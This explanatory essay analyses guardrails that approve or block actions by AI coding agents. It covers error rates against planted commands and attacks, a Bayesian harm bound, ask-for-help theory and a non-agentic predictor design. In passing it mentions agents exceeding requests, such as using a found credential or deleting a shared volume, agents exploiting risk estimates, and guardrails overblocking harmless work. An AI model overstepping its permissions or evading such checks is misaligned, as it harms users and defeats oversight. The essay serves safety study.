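Some coding agents now send risky actions to a second model, which approves or blocks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for artificial attempts to leak data and for real actions that exceeded the user's request, such as using a credential the agent happened to find. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of auto-review in OpenAI's Codex on artificial cases and on real requests that users had approved.

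Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds two tests, one with planted dangerous commands and one with attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the study's counts.

| Check and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Were the cases new to the check? |
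|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real excessive actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | No, Anthropic used them for tuning |
| Claude Code, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Not stated |
| Claude Code, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not given | Not stated |
| Claude Code, Apollo's attacks | 7%, down from 12% | Not given | Some of them |
| Codex, artificial excessive actions | 9.7% | 0.9% | Not stated |
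| Claude Code, ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 | Yes, outside researchers wrote them |

The 0.4% comes from one set of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, so it applies to both of the first two rows. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.7% for artificial attempts to hijack Codex through planted instructions.

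People did far worse than the automatic check at stopping the planted commands. The 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the automatic check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

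The miss rate on ambiguous requests was high partly because some actions, such as edits to project files, never reach the second model. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the check missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

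## Guarding against irreversible harm that has not occurred before

Anthropic and OpenAI could measure the error rates in the previous section because they had examples of harmful actions, real or artificial. An agent may also consider an action that could do permanent damage of a kind nobody has recorded. Harmless test runs can put an upper bound on the probability of such damage, but the bound falls slowly as runs accumulate.

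### What harmless trials can show

Suppose an action does harm with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent trials all turn out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula gives the earlier figures of about 300 trials for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without harm, or about 47,000 if one of them does harm. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 such actions a day would have about a 10% chance of doing harm each day.

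The trials must also represent the cases the agent will meet. A new situation has no trials, so n is 0 and any value of p fits the evidence. Results from other situations help only if some assumption connects them to the new one. Without such an assumption, 30,000 harmless deletions of unshared volumes set no limit on the damage from deleting a shared volume.

### Judging an action by the worst plausible hypothesis

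*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) connects old and new situations through hypotheses about how the world works. It compares the hypotheses to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can approve a harmful action if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper limit because it can't be lower than the right member's estimate.

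With enough hypotheses, however, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action. The guardrail therefore counts only hypotheses with enough posterior weight (probability given the observations). Suppose an agent proposes to delete a volume on an unfamiliar storage service, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Chance of harm from the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Each volume serves one environment | 90% | 0.1% |
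| Environments may share volumes, but users can undo deletions | 9% | 1% |
| Environments may share volumes, and deletions are permanent | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.7%. The guardrail instead uses the highest chance of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all likelier ones. The third hypothesis makes up 1% of the total. If α is 5%, the guardrail drops it, and the highest remaining chance of harm is 1%, so a gate that stops any action with a risk above 2% would approve the deletion. If α is 0.5%, the guardrail keeps it, and the highest chance of harm is 50%, so the gate would stop the deletion.

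As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept,

P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ max P(harm | h)

where the maximum is over the kept hypotheses h. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays among them throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ if

α < δ · (prior weight of the true hypothesis)

A hypothesis's prior weight is its probability before any observations. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and a failure allowance δ of 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

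The proof uses the quantity 1/w, where w is the posterior weight of the true hypothesis. Misleading observations can raise 1/w for a while, but it does not rise on average when the true hypothesis generates the observations. In this example, 1/w starts at 1,024, and its chance of ever reaching 20 times that value is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, someone trading a share priced at 1/w could buy at the start, sell at 20 times the purchase price and make a profit on average, which is impossible when the price doesn't rise on average. So with a probability of at least 95%, w never falls below 1/20,480 (about 0.00005), and a cutoff below that level always keeps the true hypothesis.

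Unlike the conformal guarantees, this guarantee does not need exchangeable cases, so it covers an agent whose actions change what it sees next. The 5% also applies to the whole run, not to each action. But 5% is high for severe harm. The chance that an approved action does harm can be as high as the gate's limit plus δ. To keep that total at 0.1%, an engineer could set the limit and δ at 0.05% each, but α would then have to be below about 0.0000005.

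### When the true hypothesis is missing

The bound fails if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of zero, as it does when nobody has thought of it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior weights swing forever between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

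The governor who paid for dead cobras had the same problem, because none of the causal models he considered included people breeding snakes. A very broad set of hypotheses makes such an omission less likely but leaves less prior weight for each one. With a million equally likely hypotheses, α has to be below 0.00000005 for the same 5% allowance. The guardrail then keeps hypotheses with very little support, and each of them can block an action.

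Broad sets of hypotheses are also hard to compute with. Bengio and colleagues note that estimating the posterior weights is already intractable for rich models of the world, and that finding which hypotheses to keep is much harder. They suggest training a neural network to do both, but its errors would need their own safety margin. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to exploit errors in the network's risk estimates, much as a planner exploits errors in a world model.

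The method has an advantage when the record of harm is unreliable. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the logs record harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the logs are accurate, and with a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the logs is harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it, before the logs have ever been wrong. The gate that adjusted its threshold after each result lacked this protection because it relied on the recorded harm.

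### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There were ten visible features, and each of the ten arms had a random subset of them. A hidden subset of the features was valuable, and each valuable feature added 1 to the average reward of any arm that had it. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, one for each possible hidden subset, and updated their weights after every reward.

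The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a single reward exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the average payout of the best arm in a typical episode. Pulling an arm with that average payout would cause an explosion half the time, so the most profitable arms were often the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

They compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the estimated chance of an explosion:

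- One used the true chance of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not know. It had almost no deaths at strict limits but many at a limit of 10%. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.
- One used the weighted average over all hypotheses. It had no deaths at strict limits and frequent deaths at looser ones, where it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
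- One used the highest risk among the kept hypotheses. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so deaths and rewards were both low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died.
- One used the single hypothesis with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. Its proof assumes independent observations from one unchanging source, which the bandit did not provide. It was about as cautious as the previous guardrail with a low α.

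At intermediate values of α, the guardrail based on kept hypotheses did about as well as the weighted average, though it sometimes had lower rewards and more deaths. The experiment shows that a user can trade deaths against refusals by changing α, but not that the more complicated rule gives a better tradeoff than averaging. The guarantee also provides no assurance once α exceeds 1/1,024, because the failure allowance is then above 100%.

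Another test measured how often the highest risk estimate among the kept hypotheses was at least as large as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guaranteed. But when the true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it, so its good overall results came from the less dangerous actions. Real settings would be harder than the bandit, where the true hypothesis was always on the list and there were few enough hypotheses to check them all.

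The most obvious objection to such a guardrail is that it will block too many harmless actions. Some simple hypotheses fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action, such as one that says deletions are safe until the ten-thousandth. Bengio and colleagues can limit how often the guardrail underestimates harm, but they have no limit on how much useful work it blocks, and they list this as an open problem. They suggest addressing it with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

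### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what a mentor can and cannot do for an agent. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, the chance of avoiding it over T steps is

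μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

The agent's regret is the value of this product for the mentor minus its value for the agent. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can have regret that approaches 1 as the run gets longer, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid. The only general alternative is to keep asking on a substantial share of steps.

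Their proof cuts the range of possible situations into many sections, as in this example. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two possible actions. In each section, a coin flip has decided which action is safe, and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 0.0025%. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess there, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about

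(1 − 0.000025)^450,000 ≈ 0.00001

No single wrong action is very dangerous, and a test of a few hundred actions would probably find no problem.

### When the agent can ask less often

The agent can do much better under two assumptions. Plaut and colleagues call the first local generalization: the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, the assumption is

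|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|

where |x − x′| is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. If L is 0.01 and the distance is 0.1, copying the mentor's action from x′ adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk in x.

Local generalization is not enough by itself, because the example with 10,000 sections satisfies it. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that an agent who saw the right action after every step would make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the mentor follows one of 1,000 known rules. An agent that goes with the majority of the rules not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes fewer than ten. In the example with sections, the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to predict the answers in others, so there is no general rule to learn.

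The agent in the paper asks for help at random moments to learn which of the possible policies the mentor follows. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in a sufficiently similar situation. Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk each mistake adds. If the agent makes 20 mistakes that each add at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, they add at most 2 points in total. For a longer run, the designer requires situations to be more similar before the agent acts alone. As the planned length of the run grows, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both fall towards zero.

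### Extending the result to irreversible environments

An agent could easily avoid catastrophe if it could always do nothing, but a useful agent has to get something done. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the theory to environments where the agent collects rewards and its actions can permanently change what is possible. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't go back if it picks wrongly.

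Many earlier guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or by judging it only on how well it does after the mistake. Under the second approach, an agent in Hell counts as successful because no other action there would earn it more reward. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the agent enters Hell at the first step while the mentor enters Heaven, the agent falls further behind at every later step.

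The main theorem again assumes local generalization and a learnable mentor policy. It shows that as the run gets longer, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. The key step in the proof shows that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of this kind also passes through nearly the same states as the mentor, so it collects nearly the same reward. The theorem allows infinitely many states, so the agent can't succeed by asking once in each.

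The rate of asking may fall very slowly. If a situation has n dimensions, the paper's limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

To halve this limit, a run has to be 16 times longer with one dimension and about 4 million times longer with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

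The agent also needs an accurate way to measure how similar two situations are. In the researchers' example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, usually have similar risks of being cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would be dangerous, and a better one would treat the two spots as very different. Shared and unshared storage volumes would likewise have to count as very different, even if the commands that delete them look the same. The theory also assumes that the agent sees the complete state, which the PocketOS agent did not.

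A change in the rules causes another problem, because the theory assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed. If a provider makes deletions permanent, the mentor's old answers may be wrong for a situation that looks identical to an earlier one. The distance between the two situations is zero, so the agent does not ask the mentor. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that deletes the shared volume has zero regret if the mentor would have deleted it too.

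### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail is also unsafe if its model has learned goals that it can advance by understating risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Montreal research organisation LawZero and its partners, proposes a design called Scientist AI to prevent this. The design centres on a calibrated, non-agentic predictor, which estimates what an action would cause but does not choose its answers to bring about any outcome.

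The predictor learns from data that separate claims from facts. If a manual contains the claim that users can undo deletions, the data record that the manual contains it. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, along with everything else that would explain it. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply repeating what people say or imitating their goals.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The training process must never reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. The predictor can still forecast those effects when someone asks. Separate code that people can inspect does any planning or acting, with the predictor as its guardrail.

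The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer when

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold) ≥ α

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is now a limit on the increase in risk. An increase from 0.1% to 1% gives a difference of 2.3, while an increase from 10% to 20% gives 0.8. With α = 1, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second, although the second adds about 11 times as much expected harm. An engineer who wants to minimise expected cost would therefore need a different threshold for each level of background risk.

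This guardrail uses the averaged forecast rather than the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. In the example of the unfamiliar storage service, it would estimate a risk of about 0.7%, whereas the 2024 guardrail with a small α would use 50%. It is less likely to block everything, but it lacks the 2024 guardrail's guarantee.

### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Even with an honest target, training might produce a predictor that lets a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the risk of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem is

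P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Suppose we group untrained predictors, which have random weights, by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are small. For R, the paper gives the example of a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 risky replies to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given reply, and the errors were independent, the share that misjudged all of them would be

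0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the share depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent. If the same blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. Errors with a shared cause were common in the experiments on ensembles and on repeated samples from language models.

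The argument about C is that training does not select for dangerous predictors, because it does not reward predictors for their effects on the world. C would be large only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that training does favour. The paper does not calculate C or R for any predictor. It suggests searching for dangerous predictors at each level of loss, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

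The theorem is about harm that requires many coordinated errors, such as a system gradually escaping human control, but the PocketOS deletion required only one wrong estimate. The paper also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which a system can easily make when it encounters an unfamiliar hazard.

The theorem also defines danger by the posterior's own probabilities. If the data contain no sign that a storage service deletes backups together with volumes, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still approve deleting a volume. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data reveal a given hazard. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events have operated in the past, so that old data can inform new predictions.

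Small risks can also add up. If each release raises the logit of harm by 0.1, which is below the guardrail's limit, and the increases accumulate, then 50 releases turn a 0.1% chance of harm into about 13%. The paper therefore requires a separate check that the total risk stays acceptable, and suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

### Objections and evidence

Bengio and colleagues argue that training a predictor for accuracy would not teach it to influence events so that its forecasts come true, because training uses only a fixed set of data and the predictor gains nothing in training by changing the world. A forecast can still affect its own outcome, as when a predicted fall in a share price makes people sell. The design therefore requires a released forecast to remain correct after its own effect is taken into account. If several forecasts meet that condition, the separate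 code can choose the safest.

The predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by having it reason through written statements, each with a probability that auditors can check for consistency. They acknowledge that this does not reveal knowledge the network cannot express in words.

The paper handles uncertainty by widening safety margins and withholding more answers, which makes excessive caution worse. It gives no upper limit on how much useful work the guardrail would block. It also assumes that withholding is safe, though it acknowledges that settings where doing nothing is risky need a separate analysis. The earlier example of a database migration that stops halfway is one such case. A gate for an agent therefore needs a default action known to be safe.

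The paper reports no experiments. It sets requirements for separating claims from facts but does not give a complete method. Tests of other guardrails based on predictions have had mixed results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a world model predicts whether a proposed action will lead to a risky state, which safety rules it will break and why. Blocking actions based on these predictions gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The guardrail could also reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and it made them much more expensive to run. Giving the predictions a larger role did not consistently make the agents safer.

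*AI Safety* (2026) treats LawZero's predictor as part of a larger system in which other, partly independent controls check its assessments. A second check adds less protection the more its mistakes overlap with the predictor's. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss the same actions.
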